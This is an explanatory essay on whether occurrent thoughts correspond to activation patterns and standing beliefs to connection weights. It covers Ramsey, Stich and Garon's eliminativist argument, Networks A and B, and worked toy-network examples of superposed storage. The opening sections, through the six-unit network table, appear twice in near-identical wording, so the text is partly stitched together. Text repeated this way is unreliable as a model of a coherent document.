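# Occurrent thoughts as activation patterns and standing beliefs in connection weights

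## What are occurrent thoughts and standing beliefs, and how does a neural network carry information?

A belief is the attitude a person has when they regard something as true. People explain what others do by citing their beliefs and desires. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one inside. Philosophers call explaining behavior this way common-sense psychology, or folk psychology. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, in a brain or in a computer. It carries information both in the activity of its units at a given moment and in the strengths of the connections between them, which persist from one moment to the next. Similarly, a person has only a few thoughts at any moment but believes a great many things. Philosophers have disputed since at least 1990 whether thoughts correspond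 to the activity and beliefs to the connection strengths.

### A belief kept for years and a thought that lasts a moment

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) ask their readers whether kangaroos are marsupials. They suppose that most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but had probably not used the belief that day until asked. The belief is occurrent, or active in the mind, for the few seconds in which a reader thinks of it. The rest of the time it is a standing belief, which the reader still holds without thinking of it.

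Some distinction between occurrent thoughts and standing beliefs seems unavoidable. In his Gifford lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, H. H. Price gave the example of his own belief that Rome was founded in 753 BC, which he had accepted from his teachers and held ever since without constantly thinking of it. He pointed out that if believing something required thinking of it, people would lose most or all of their beliefs whenever they fell asleep.

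Philosophers also call standing beliefs "dispositional", because they resemble the dispositions of ordinary things. Salt, for example, is soluble in water even while it sits in a dry cupboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely comes to mind, but he has the belief all along, and it gives rise to the thought when circumstances call for it. Price described a disposition as a series of conditional statements about what would happen to a thing in various circumstances. A rubber band that nobody ever touches can still be elastic, because calling it elastic means that it would return to roughly its old length if someone stretched it and let go, and to roughly its old shape if someone bent it.

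A standing belief is one that does not depend on being thought of, however briefly the person holds it. In Price's example, a motorist on a hot afternoon believes for a second or two that there is water on the road ahead, then sees that it was a mirage. A rubber band's elasticity can be similarly short-lived, since strong sunlight can destroy it in a few days.

Philosophers disagree about whether a momentary thought should be called a "belief" at all. On the analysis Price expounded, believing is only ever a disposition, which produces the thought that kangaroos are marsupials just as solubility produces an actual dissolving. "Occurrent thought" is the safer term because both sides accept that such thoughts exist.

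People would agree with many propositions that they have neither thought about nor stored. Presumably no reader had ever considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet any reader would immediately agree that he was not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this a tacit belief, one that a person can easily derive from things they do believe. Someone who believes that there are eight planets will also agree that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it is hard to believe that they store each of these separately. The boundary of tacit belief is also blurred because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes, quick derivation is a matter of degree. A person's readiness to agree with a sentence is therefore weak evidence that anything in them corresponds to that particular sentence, and the same is true of a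 network that answers a question correctly.

### A network of six units

Each unit in an artificial network is a place in a calculation that holds a number called its activation. Input units receive their activations from outside the network, output units hold the result, and hidden units come in between. A connection weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. If the weight is negative, activity in the sending unit lowers the receiving unit's activation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual procedure, in which each receiving unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and adjusts the sum by a simple rule. Many networks also give each unit a bias, a fixed number added to its sum whatever the input.

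A simple example is a network that only sorts animals into marsupials and others. It has three input units (kangaroo, wombat, dog), two hidden units and one output unit. The kangaroo unit has weights of 2 and 1 to the two hidden units, the wombat unit has weights of 1 and 2, and the dog unit has weights of 1 and −1. Each hidden unit has a weight of 1 to the output unit, which has a bias of −2. The hidden units have no bias, and any sum below zero becomes zero.

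To ask about kangaroos, someone sets the kangaroo unit to 1 and leaves the other inputs at 0. The hidden units take the values 2 and 1. The output unit adds these and subtracts 2 to get 1, which stands for "marsupial". For a dog, the hidden units take the values 1 and 0, so the output sum is −1, which the rule changes to 0.

| Input | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 2, 1 | 1 |
| Wombat | 1, 2 | 1 |
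| Dog | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each row of the table is an activation pattern, the set of values that the units take while the network processes a given input. The last row shows the network after the input is gone. Every activation is zero, so an observer who could see only the units' activity could not tell this network from one that had never learned anything about animals. The eight weights and the bias, however, are unchanged. Setting the kangaroo unit to 1 again brings back the values 2 and 1, even though the pattern itself was not stored anywhere in the meantime, because the weights determine the result of the calculation.

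Here the weights were simply chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

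## What are occurrent thoughts and standing beliefs, and how does a neural network carry information?

A belief is the attitude a person has when they regard something as true. People explain what others do by citing their beliefs and desires. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one inside. Philosophers call this practice common-sense psychology, or folk psychology. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, in a brain or in a computer. It carries information in the activity of its units at a given moment and in the strengths of the connections between them, which persist from one moment to the next. Similarly, a person has only a few thoughts at any moment but believes a great many things. Philosophers have disputed since at least 1990 whether thoughts correspond to the activity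 of the units and beliefs to the connection strengths.

### A belief kept for years and a thought that lasts a moment

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, ask their readers whether they believe that kangaroos are marsupials. They suppose that the readers have believed this for years but in all likelihood had not used the belief that day until they were asked. The belief is occurrent, meaning active in the mind, for the few seconds in which a reader thinks about it. The rest of the time it is a standing belief, which the reader keeps without thinking about it.

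Some distinction between occurrent thoughts and standing beliefs seems unavoidable. In *The Dispositional Analysis*, from the Gifford Lectures, H. H. Price gave the example of his own belief that Rome was founded in 753 BC, which he had accepted from his teachers and held for many years without constantly thinking of it. He pointed out that if believing something required thinking of it, people would lose most or all of their beliefs every time they fell asleep.

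Philosophers also call standing beliefs "dispositional", because they resemble the dispositions of ordinary things. Salt is soluble in water even while it sits in a dry cupboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Harry, who believes plaid ties are hideous even though the thought rarely comes to mind. Price described a disposition as a series of conditional statements about what would happen to a thing in various circumstances. Calling a rubber band elastic, even one that nobody ever touches, means claiming that it would return to roughly its old length if someone stretched it and let go, and to roughly its old shape if someone bent it.

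A belief is "standing" if the person can have it without thinking of it. It need not last long, just as a rubber band's elasticity can be destroyed by a few days of strong sunlight. In Price's example, a motorist on a hot afternoon believes for a second or two that there is water on the road ahead, then decides it was a mirage.

Philosophers disagree about whether a momentary thought counts as a belief. On the analysis Price expounded, believing is always a disposition, and the thought that kangaroos are marsupials is at most something the disposition produces. "Occurrent thought" is the safer term because both sides can accept that such thoughts exist.

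Many propositions fit neither category. Presumably few readers have ever considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet any of them would immediately agree that he was not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this a tacit belief, one that a person has never had in mind but can easily derive from things they do believe. Someone who believes that there are eight planets will also agree that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it seems unlikely that they store each of these beliefs separately. The category also has a blurred boundary because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief notes, the quickness of a derivation is a matter of degree. So a person's readiness to agree with a sentence is weak evidence that anything in them corresponds to that sentence in particular, and the same is true of a network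 that answers a question correctly.

### A network of six units

Each unit of an artificial network holds a number, its activation. Input units take their numbers from outside, output units hold the result, and hidden units come in between. A connection weight is a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. If the weight is negative, activity in the sending unit tends to lower the receiving unit's activation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual procedure, in which each receiving unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and adjusts the sum by some simple rule. Many networks also give a unit a bias, a fixed number added to its sum whatever the input.

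A simple example is a network that only sorts animals into marsupials and others. It has three input units (kangaroo, wombat, dog), two hidden units and one output unit. The kangaroo unit has weights of 2 and 1 to the two hidden units, the wombat unit has weights of 1 and 2, and the dog unit has weights of 1 and −1. Both hidden units have a weight of 1 to the output unit, which has a bias of −2. The hidden units have no bias, and any sum below zero becomes zero.

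To ask about kangaroos, we set the kangaroo unit to 1 and leave the other inputs at 0. The hidden units then take the values 2 and 1. The output unit adds these and subtracts 2, giving 1, which stands for "marsupial". For a dog, the hidden units take the values 1 and 0, so the result is −1, which the rule changes to 0.

| Input | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 2, 1 | 1 |
| Wombat | 1, 2 | 1 |
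| Dog | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each row of the table gives an activation pattern, the set of values that the units take while the network processes a given input. In the last row, the input is gone and every activation is back at zero, so an observer who could see only the activations could not tell this network from an untrained one. The eight weights and the bias, however, are unchanged. If the kangaroo unit is set to 1 again, the values 2 and 1 return because the weights determine the result, even though the pattern itself was not stored anywhere in the meantime.

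The weights in this example were chosen for convenience. In practice a training procedure finds them, usually starting from random values. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who developed such procedures, described the steps for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 256 input units for the points of the image and 10 output units for the possible digits. The trainer presents an image, compares the activity of the output units with the activity they should have, and squares the difference to get the error. The procedure then changes each weight to reduce the error, and repeats with another image.

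Suppose that, partway through training, the marsupial network's weight from the first hidden unit to the output is only 0.6, with everything else as above. The kangaroo input then gives an output of 2 × 0.6 + 1 − 2, or 0.2. The right answer is 1, so the error is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. A training step that raises the weight to 0.7 brings the output to 0.4 and the error down to 0.36. It also moves the output for wombats from 0.6 to 0.7, although the step used only the kangaroo input. Real training adjusts all the weights a little at each step, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

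Activity can outlast its input in recurrent networks, which have connections leading back from later units to earlier ones. In the sentence-processing network that Jeffrey Elman built in 1991, a set of extra units saved the hidden values after each word and fed them back in with the next word, so the network kept a rudimentary record of the sentence so far. Activations and weights therefore differ more in role than in how long they last. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed during processing and change when the network learns.

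James McClelland and David Rumelhart built a model of human memory on this division in 1985. In their model, a network processes information by forming patterns of activation over its units, and the memory trace of an event is the change in connection strengths that this processing causes.

### What common sense requires of beliefs

Whether such a system could have beliefs depends on what beliefs have to be like. According to Ramsey, Stich and Garon, it is part of common-sense psychology that beliefs and similar attitudes, such as desires, are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause further attitudes and behaviour. They called this cluster of claims propositional modularity, a label Stich had suggested in 1983. Propositional modularity is unrelated to the better-known idea that the mind contains special-purpose modules for tasks such as vision.

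Functional discreteness shows up in the way people talk about forgetting. Henry hides his car keys in the refrigerator, takes a nap, and wakes having completely forgotten where they are, though he has forgotten nothing else. Nobody finds the story incoherent. Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that a person who already has the necessary background knowledge can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay as they were. They acknowledged that Henry had to know a good deal about cars, keys and refrigerators to believe the keys were there, and that acquiring this belief may have led him to others, such as that the keys are not in his jacket.

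The requirement of meaning is that a belief has its effects because of what it is about. People who believe that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and who then learn that there is snow there, typically conclude that the train will be late. According to common sense, this generalization holds for everyone who has those two beliefs, however much they differ otherwise.

Common sense also assumes that one attitude can cause an action while another that could have caused the same action plays no part. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and wants to talk to her research assistant, and she believes that she can do either at the office. She goes to the office. She may have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though wanting to send e-mail would have been enough by itself on another day. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which desire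 caused her to go. Ramsey and colleagues used these requirements to argue that if networks of a certain kind are the right account of human memory, beliefs do not exist.

### Three meanings of "discrete"

The word "discrete" can cover at least three relations, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart.

Two things are *physically distinct* when the parts that realize them do not overlap. Two keys on a ring are physically distinct because no piece of metal belongs to both.

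States are *functionally discrete* when one can appear, disappear or have effects while others of the same kind go on unaffected. They do not need separate physical parts. The current in a radio aerial is the sum of the signals from different stations, yet one station can go off the air without disturbing the others. Discrete states can also be hard to locate. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of a word processor, where the computer may scatter the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses. Even a person with a full list of the memory's contents would struggle to find the sentence, but someone who knew the system could erase it and leave the other sentences intact.

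Separate parts can still depend on one another. In an old string of Christmas lights, the bulbs are separate objects wired in series, so when one fails they all go dark.

States are *dispositionally distinct* when they differ in what the thing would do under some condition, regardless of what inside it is responsible for the difference. For example, a key may open both the front door and the garage. These are two dispositions, because the key could easily have had just one of them. But the same teeth account for both, so filing down a tooth may well remove both. Philosophers call the structure that gives a thing a disposition the disposition's *causal basis*, and the key's two dispositions share one.

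Two beliefs can easily stand in this last relation. The belief that kangaroos are marsupials and the belief that wombats are marsupials are dispositionally distinct if there is some circumstance, such as a question about wombats, in which a person with only one of them would think or act differently from a person with only the other. They are functionally discrete if a person could also lose the wombat belief and keep the kangaroo belief with nothing else disturbed. They are physically distinct only if each has its own part of the brain, or its own weights in a network. In the six-unit network above, the answers about kangaroos and wombats depend on the same two weights into the output unit, so the beliefs are not physically distinct. They are still dispositionally distinct, because the two inputs lead to different hidden patterns, and someone could set the weights so that the network classified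 only one of the two animals as a marsupial.

### The proposed match

The two pairings suggest that an occurrent thought is an activation pattern and a standing belief is something the connection weights preserve. Thinking that kangaroos are marsupials would then be a matter of the network's units briefly taking certain values, while believing it when asleep would be a matter of having weights that produce those values given the right prompt.

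A standing belief preserved in the weights might be a particular set of weights, much as a record is a page in a filing cabinet. Each belief would then need an identifiable portion of the weights. The belief might instead be a disposition to produce a certain activation pattern, with the weights as its causal basis, in which case every belief could draw on all of them.

The proposal also differs from the warehouse picture of memory, in which a person stores a representation and later retrieves that same representation. In the six-unit network, the weights stay in place and the activation pattern is produced anew each time, so the lasting state and the passing state are different kinds of numbers in different places. Testing whether the proposal fits real networks and brains therefore means asking whether single thoughts correspond to identifiable activation patterns or parts of them, and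 whether the information preserved in the weights divides into single beliefs in any of the three senses of "discrete".

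## Why did Ramsey, Stich and Garon deny that beliefs are activation patterns or dispositions to produce them?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that activation patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. Dispositions to produce those patterns do last, but they argued that a network with shared weights cannot use one disposition while leaving another idle, as people seem to do with their beliefs. They made both objections near the end of a longer argument that networks of a certain kind contain nothing that could be a belief.

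### The conditional thesis

Eliminativism about something is the view that it does not exist. For example, nearly everyone is now an eliminativist about witches. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if networks of a particular kind give the best account of human memory, then eliminativism about beliefs is true. They took no position on whether such networks do give the best account, because in 1990 they thought it was too early to tell. A reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can run the argument in reverse and conclude that these networks do not give the best account of memory.

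Some critics objected that a network might learn twenty propositions but never hundreds of thousands. Others pointed out that a person who hears once that the car keys are in the refrigerator simply remembers it, while a network needs massive retraining to take in one new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues thought they could answer both objections but did not need to, because their thesis was a conditional, and a conditional with a false "if" clause is still true. But because it is conditional, the thesis implies nothing about anyone's actual beliefs until somebody shows that human memory works the way they describe.

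The networks had to meet three conditions:

1. The network spreads its information widely over the weights and biases, so that nobody can isolate the part that represents a particular proposition.
2. The hidden units are "subsymbolic", meaning that no single unit or small group of units stands for anything as recognizable as fur or fins. The word comes from Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, who described networks whose variables correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use.
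3. The modeller offers the network as a theory of psychology, in competition with other theories of the same phenomena. A modeller might instead offer it as a theory of the hardware on which a more traditional psychology runs, and then beliefs could still exist at the higher level.

Even if common sense is wrong about beliefs, showing that there are none takes a further argument. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets he spoke of exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts light, which scientists came to identify with electromagnetic radiation, with demons, which resemble nothing in modern theories of mental disorder. Ramsey and colleagues grouped beliefs with caloric, the fluid that scientists once took to be heat, because they found nothing in the networks similar enough to a belief. They admitted that "similar enough" is a judgment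 call. A year later, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich argued that the question of whether beliefs exist probably has no determinate answer, because people have no clear intuitions about whether the terms of a seriously mistaken theory refer to anything. The claim about how networks store information does not depend on settling this question.

### Networks A and B

Earlier psychologists often modelled memory as a "semantic network", which is closer to a labelled diagram than to a neural network. Each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one proposition without changing the others, and a search for one fact may finish without activating the node for another, such as "Cats have paws".

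Ramsey and colleagues built a neural network, Network A, to do part of the same job. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to classify 16 simple propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. The first eight input units coded the animal and the last eight coded the property. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". They used backpropagation, a standard error-reducing procedure, until the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

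| Proposition | Animal code | Property code | Correct answer | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True | A and B |
| Cats have fleas | 11001100 | 00111111 | True | A and B |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | False | A and B |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 | True | Neither |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | True | B only |

The network also generalized. Its training had covered fur, paws, fleas and legs for dogs, but only fur, paws and fleas for cats. It still correctly answered "true" to "Cats have legs" and "false" to "Cats have scales", both of which were new to it. This is a little like a tacit belief, since the network was right about cats' legs without having been trained on them.

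The input codes show how much of the network the propositions share. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights and five biases. "Dogs have fur" activates eight input units, which connect to the hidden units through 32 weights. "Cats have fleas" activates six of the same eight, so it uses 24 of those 32 weights. Every answer also uses the four weights into the output unit and all five biases. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a role in a computation, because no part of the network is that representation.

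Network B had the same design and training as Network A, except that its training set also included "Fish have eggs". Adding that proposition to a semantic network would add one node. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues could not match the differences to any single proposition.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks that start training from different random weights typically end up with different weights throughout, even if they learn the same propositions. Some of the differences between A and B may have had nothing to do with the proposition that fish have eggs. Retraining a single network gives a cleaner comparison, and Stich had described such a case two years earlier in *From connectionism to eliminativism*. A network that used to answer "yes" to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" learns to answer "no". A symbolic model could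 record the change by adding a negation sign to one stored sentence, but Stich wrote that in the neural network, weights throughout the network would readjust. He was describing how such networks generally behave and did not report an experiment.

The published codes also contain an exception to the claim that each weight serves many propositions. "Fish have eggs" is the only one of the 17 propositions that switches on the first two property units. For every other proposition those units are at 0, so the eight weights leading out of them have no effect on the answer. Someone could adjust these eight weights until "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden pattern as "Fish have legs", because two of the weights lead to each hidden unit and can make up any difference. Network B would then reject "Fish have eggs" and answer the other sixteen exactly as before, so this one proposition can be removed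 alone. This is an accident of the coding, and no other proposition has an input unit to itself.

Ramsey and colleagues drew a second argument from the two networks. In common-sense psychology, people generalize about those who share a belief, such as the belief that dogs have fur. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on a few more or fewer propositions. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks share no feature of their units and weights that would support a generalization. They called the group "a chaotically disjunctive set", meaning that its members share no feature except the one that defines the set. They did not report a systematic search for a shared feature, so their claim is better read as a challenge to find one.

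### Could the belief be the pattern?

Several people, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, suggested that Ramsey and colleagues should have looked for the beliefs in the activation patterns of the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, where each proposition has its own point. On this proposal, the belief that dogs have fur is the state of being at the point (21, 75, 73, 12), which is discrete even though the weights that produce it are shared.

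Ramsey and colleagues found it "singularly implausible" that beliefs are activation patterns, for two reasons. First, beliefs last, as the one about kangaroos does, but the network has a given activation pattern only while the relevant proposition is its input. Second, people have an enormous number of beliefs at once, but the four hidden units can have only one set of values at a time. If patterns were beliefs, Network A would have at most one belief at any moment and none between questions.

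This seems decisive against the idea that standing beliefs are activation patterns in Network A. It does not count against the idea that occurrent thoughts are activation patterns, since such thoughts are supposed to be brief and few.

The proposal also has a difficulty that Ramsey and colleagues did not raise. Network A also produces a hidden pattern for "Fish have legs", which it classifies as false. Having the pattern for a proposition is therefore more like considering it than believing it. To count as an occurrent belief, a pattern would also have to cause the output unit to produce the output for "true".

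### Could the belief be the disposition?

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that beliefs are dispositions to produce activation patterns rather than the patterns themselves. The belief that dogs have fur would then be the network's disposition to arrive at (21, 75, 73, 12) when it receives that proposition. Network A has this disposition whatever its units are doing, and it can have any number of others at the same time. Some of those who made the suggestion added that it would explain the distinction between occurrent and standing beliefs, with patterns as occurrent beliefs and dispositions as standing ones.

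Ramsey and colleagues agreed that the dispositions endure, but objected that they are "not the right sort of enduring states". They used a detective story to explain why.

A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he passed the evening in the village hotel and took the morning train home. Clouseau, however, has long believed that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He infers that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he may have used only his belief about the train, only his belief about the hotel, or both. He may also have reached the conclusion some time ago and now just be reporting it. On the common-sense view, one of these histories is the true one, as with Alice's trip to the office. When Stich later restated the argument, he used the name "principle of individual efficacy" for the claim that there is typically a definite answer to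 whether a particular belief played a part in a particular episode.

Suppose a network like A stores all this. When it receives the proposition that the butler is lying, it takes on one activation pattern. It is also disposed to take on another pattern if it receives the proposition about the train, and another for the proposition about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues could find no clear meaning in the claim that the train disposition contributed to the network's reaction while the hotel disposition did not. Both dispositions are facts about what the same weights would do with other inputs, and Ramsey and colleagues call each "functionally inseparable" from the other.

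Some weights can be idle in a given computation, but they do not belong to any particular belief. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", eight of its input units are at 0, so the 32 weights leading out of them have no effect. Some of those idle weights are used for "Dogs have legs", which also depends on weights that are used for "Dogs have fur".

However, Clouseau reasons from one belief to another, and Network A was not built to do that. It takes in one proposition, gives one verdict and stops. It cannot draw a conclusion from the belief about the train rather than the one about the hotel, so it is unsurprising that nothing in it corresponds to that difference. A network that reasoned in steps might produce the pattern for the train proposition on its way to the conclusion and never produce the pattern for the hotel proposition. Reasoning from the train belief would then differ from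 reasoning from the hotel belief, even if the same weights stored both. Whether that difference would be enough for the common-sense view depends on whether the standing belief itself has to be active or only the thought it gives rise to.

Other philosophers soon disputed the reply. Andy Clark, for example, proposed asking what Clouseau would have concluded without the train belief. Stich answered that Clouseau might then have drawn the same conclusion from the hotel belief.

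### The premises behind the replies

The two replies rest on three premises, and evidence against one need not count against the others.

1. *Beliefs endure.* People keep a great many beliefs at once, including while they are not using them. This is close to being true by definition for standing beliefs, and anyone who thinks that only occurrent thoughts are patterns can accept it.
2. *A network has only one activation pattern at a time.* This is true of Network A, whose hidden units keep nothing from one question to the next. It is less clearly true of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, which keeps a separate set of vectors for each earlier piece of the text it is processing.
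3. *Dispositions that share weights are inseparable.* The network cannot use one while another is idle. Ramsey and colleagues based this on the sharing of weights and on their own failure to make sense of the alternative. They did not report trying to remove or disable a single proposition in either network.

Ramsey and colleagues showed that the propositions in Network A are not physically distinct, but they needed to show that they are not functionally discrete. Critics pointed out this gap using the example of the word processor, whose sentences are physically scattered but can still be erased. They argued that a trained network might likewise contain a discrete code that nobody had noticed. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling this out, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their case. They thought the critics had to show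 that a hidden code was likely, not just possible.

The concession matters because the first condition on their list limits the thesis to networks in which nobody can isolate a particular proposition. If someone found a discrete code in Network A, the conditional thesis could still be true, but it would no longer apply to Network A.

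## How can many beliefs share the same weights, and can one still be changed alone?

Many associations can share one set of weights because each association adds a small amount to every weight. A trainer can still change one association without affecting the rest, as long as the weight change doesn't alter the network's outputs for the inputs that the others depend on. So the propositions in Ramsey and colleagues' Network A may still be separable, even though they share weights. A network with four weights is enough to show why.

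### Spreading an item out and sharing the space

Calling a network's storage "distributed" can mean either of two things, which Tim van Gelder tried to separate in *What is the "D" in "PDP"?* (1991). (PDP stands for "parallel distributed processing", an influential approach to neural networks.) Sometimes people mean that one item is spread over many parts, which van Gelder called being "extended". Extended storage can protect against damage. Medieval scribes made many copies of a manuscript, so the text survived if one copy burned, though each copy might contain only that text.

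The other meaning is superposed storage, in which many items occupy the same parts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart tried to capture both ideas in 1986 by defining a distributed representation as a pattern of activity over many elements, each of which helps represent many things. Van Gelder objected that a pocket calculator fits this definition. It represents a number as a string of bits, and each bit helps represent many numbers over a long calculation.

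The calculator's register, however, holds only one number at a time. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder argued that distribution essentially means that a single state represents many contents at once. Network A's hidden units, like the register, hold one content at a time, but its weights hold all sixteen propositions at once.

Superposition also comes in degrees. A system may use only some of its resources for any given item, so two items can overlap partly (LibreTexts, *Local versus Distributed Representations*). Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with overlap in the weights, but the word has a newer use for features that overlap in a single activation pattern. Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023) discusses how the two ideas are related.

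### Two facts in four weights

A simple example is a network with four input units connected directly to one output unit. It has four weights, written as a list w, and no bias. Its output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. This is the dot product of w and the input x, written w·x. An output of +1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means the network has no answer.

Suppose a network encodes "Kangaroos are marsupials" as x₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and "Dogs are marsupials" as x₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1). The network should answer +1 to the first and −1 to the second.

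A simple way to store an association is to multiply the input by the right answer and add the result to the weights. This is a version of the Hebb rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one helps fire the other. If the weights start at zero, the rule gives w = x₁ − x₂ = (0, 1, 0, 1). The answer about kangaroos is then ½ + ½ = 1, and the answer about dogs is −½ − ½ = −1.

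The two facts do not disturb each other because their inputs are orthogonal, meaning that x₁·x₂ = 0. The textbook chapter *Learning in PDP Models* shows that each association stored by the Hebb rule contributes to the output in proportion to the dot product of the new input and the stored one. So when the network receives the kangaroo code, the dog association contributes nothing.

Suppose someone wants the network to forget about dogs. Adding x₂ back cancels what the network learned about them and leaves w = (½, ½, ½, ½). Every weight has changed, two going up by ½ and two down by ½. The answer about dogs is now 0, but the answer about kangaroos is still exactly 1.

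The two facts are therefore not physically distinct, but a trainer can remove one and keep the other. This weakens the argument from Networks A and B, which differed in many weights although their training differed by only one proposition. Erasing one fact from the four-weight network changed every weight but left the other fact intact. If storage is superposed, changing a single fact should change many weights.

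### Adding a third fact

The kangaroo and dog codes were chosen to be orthogonal, but most input codes are not orthogonal to each other. Let the code for "Cats are marsupials" be x₃ = ½(1, 1, 1, −1), with −1 as the right answer. Its dot product with each of the other two codes is ½.

With w = (0, 1, 0, 1), the network gives 0 for cats. The Hebb rule subtracts x₃ from w, which corrects the answer about cats but also changes the other two. Engineers call this crosstalk.

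| State of the network | Weights | Kangaroos | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts stored | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cats added by the Hebb rule | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Cats added with a correction | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

To make the correction in the last row, the trainer removes the part of x₃ that overlaps with the old inputs. Since the overlap with each is ½, the remainder is x₃ − ½x₁ − ½x₂ = (0, ½, 0, −½). This remainder is orthogonal to x₁ and x₂, so adding any multiple of it to the weights leaves the answers about kangaroos and dogs unchanged. Its dot product with x₃ is ½, so subtracting it twice moves the answer about cats from 0 to −1. In general, a trainer avoids crosstalk by changing the weights only in directions orthogonal to the old inputs.

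Network B's "Fish have eggs" was a special case of this, because it had some weights that no other proposition used. In the four-weight network, every code has a non-zero value at every input, so every proposition uses every weight, and the unused direction is a combination of weights.

The corrected network has only one non-zero weight, which produces all three answers. Facts can evidently be superposed without being spread across many weights. The three zeros still matter, since changing any one of them would alter all three answers. A trainer can still remove any one fact without changing the other answers. For example, subtracting (½, 0, ½, 1) from the weights changes the kangaroo answer to 0 and leaves the dog and cat answers at −1.

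Damage is much less selective. Setting the fourth weight to zero would erase all three facts. LibreTexts describes an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem and then disabled its 16 hidden units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more specific the deficit. An experimenter who only destroys parts of a network might conclude that its facts are inseparable, when a coordinated change to several weights would have separated them.

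### Finding the correction by training

Ordinary training can also reach the corrected weights. The delta rule, which *Learning in PDP Models* traces to work around 1960, changes each weight in proportion to the error times the input value. If some set of weights gives the right answers, applying the rule repeatedly brings the errors arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose the trainer starts from (0, 1, 0, 1) and fully corrects the answer about cats, then the one about kangaroos, then the one about dogs. After this round the weights are (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5). The answers about kangaroos and dogs are right again, and the one about cats is −0.5, halfway to its correct value. Each further round halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (0, 0, 0, 2).

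This works only because the trainer goes back over the old facts. Training on cats alone would stop at the second row of the table, where the other two answers are disturbed, and the interference can be much worse in larger networks when training moves on to something new. Andy Clark argued in *Superpositional connectionism* that the effects of superposed storage show up mainly during learning and later retraining. So two systems that give the same answers now could change in quite different ways with further training.

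Both methods need information about the old inputs. The direct correction uses those inputs to work out which directions are free, and repeated training presents them again. *Associative recall of memory without errors* describes a larger network that can perfectly recall any set of linearly independent patterns, but its learning procedure is "nonlocal": the change to a connection depends on more than the activity of the two units it joins. The Hebb rule needs only those two activities. So a harmless change may exist even if a given system has no way to find it.

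### How many facts fit

After storing three facts, the four-weight network has one unused direction, (1, 0, −1, 0). It can use this direction to store a fact about koalas, provided the first and third values of their code differ. If the code is ½(1, 1, −1, −1), the network at first outputs −1 instead of the correct +1. Adding twice the unused direction changes the weights to w = (2, 0, −2, 2), which gives +1 for koalas and keeps the other three outputs the same.

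Four weights can fix the answers to at most four linearly independent inputs, meaning that none of the inputs is a sum of multiples of the others. Once four such answers are stored, any further input is a sum of multiples of those four inputs, so the stored answers determine its answer.

Sometimes the restriction appears well before the network is full. Let the code for "Wombats are marsupials" be ½(1, −1, 1, 1), which equals x₁ + x₂ − x₃. Once the network has the right answers for kangaroos, dogs and cats, its answer about wombats has to be 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The overlap between the codes lets the network get this answer right without being trained on it. But if the same code stood for "Rabbits are marsupials", the overlap would make the answer wrong, and no setting of the four weights could correct it without spoiling one of the other three answers.

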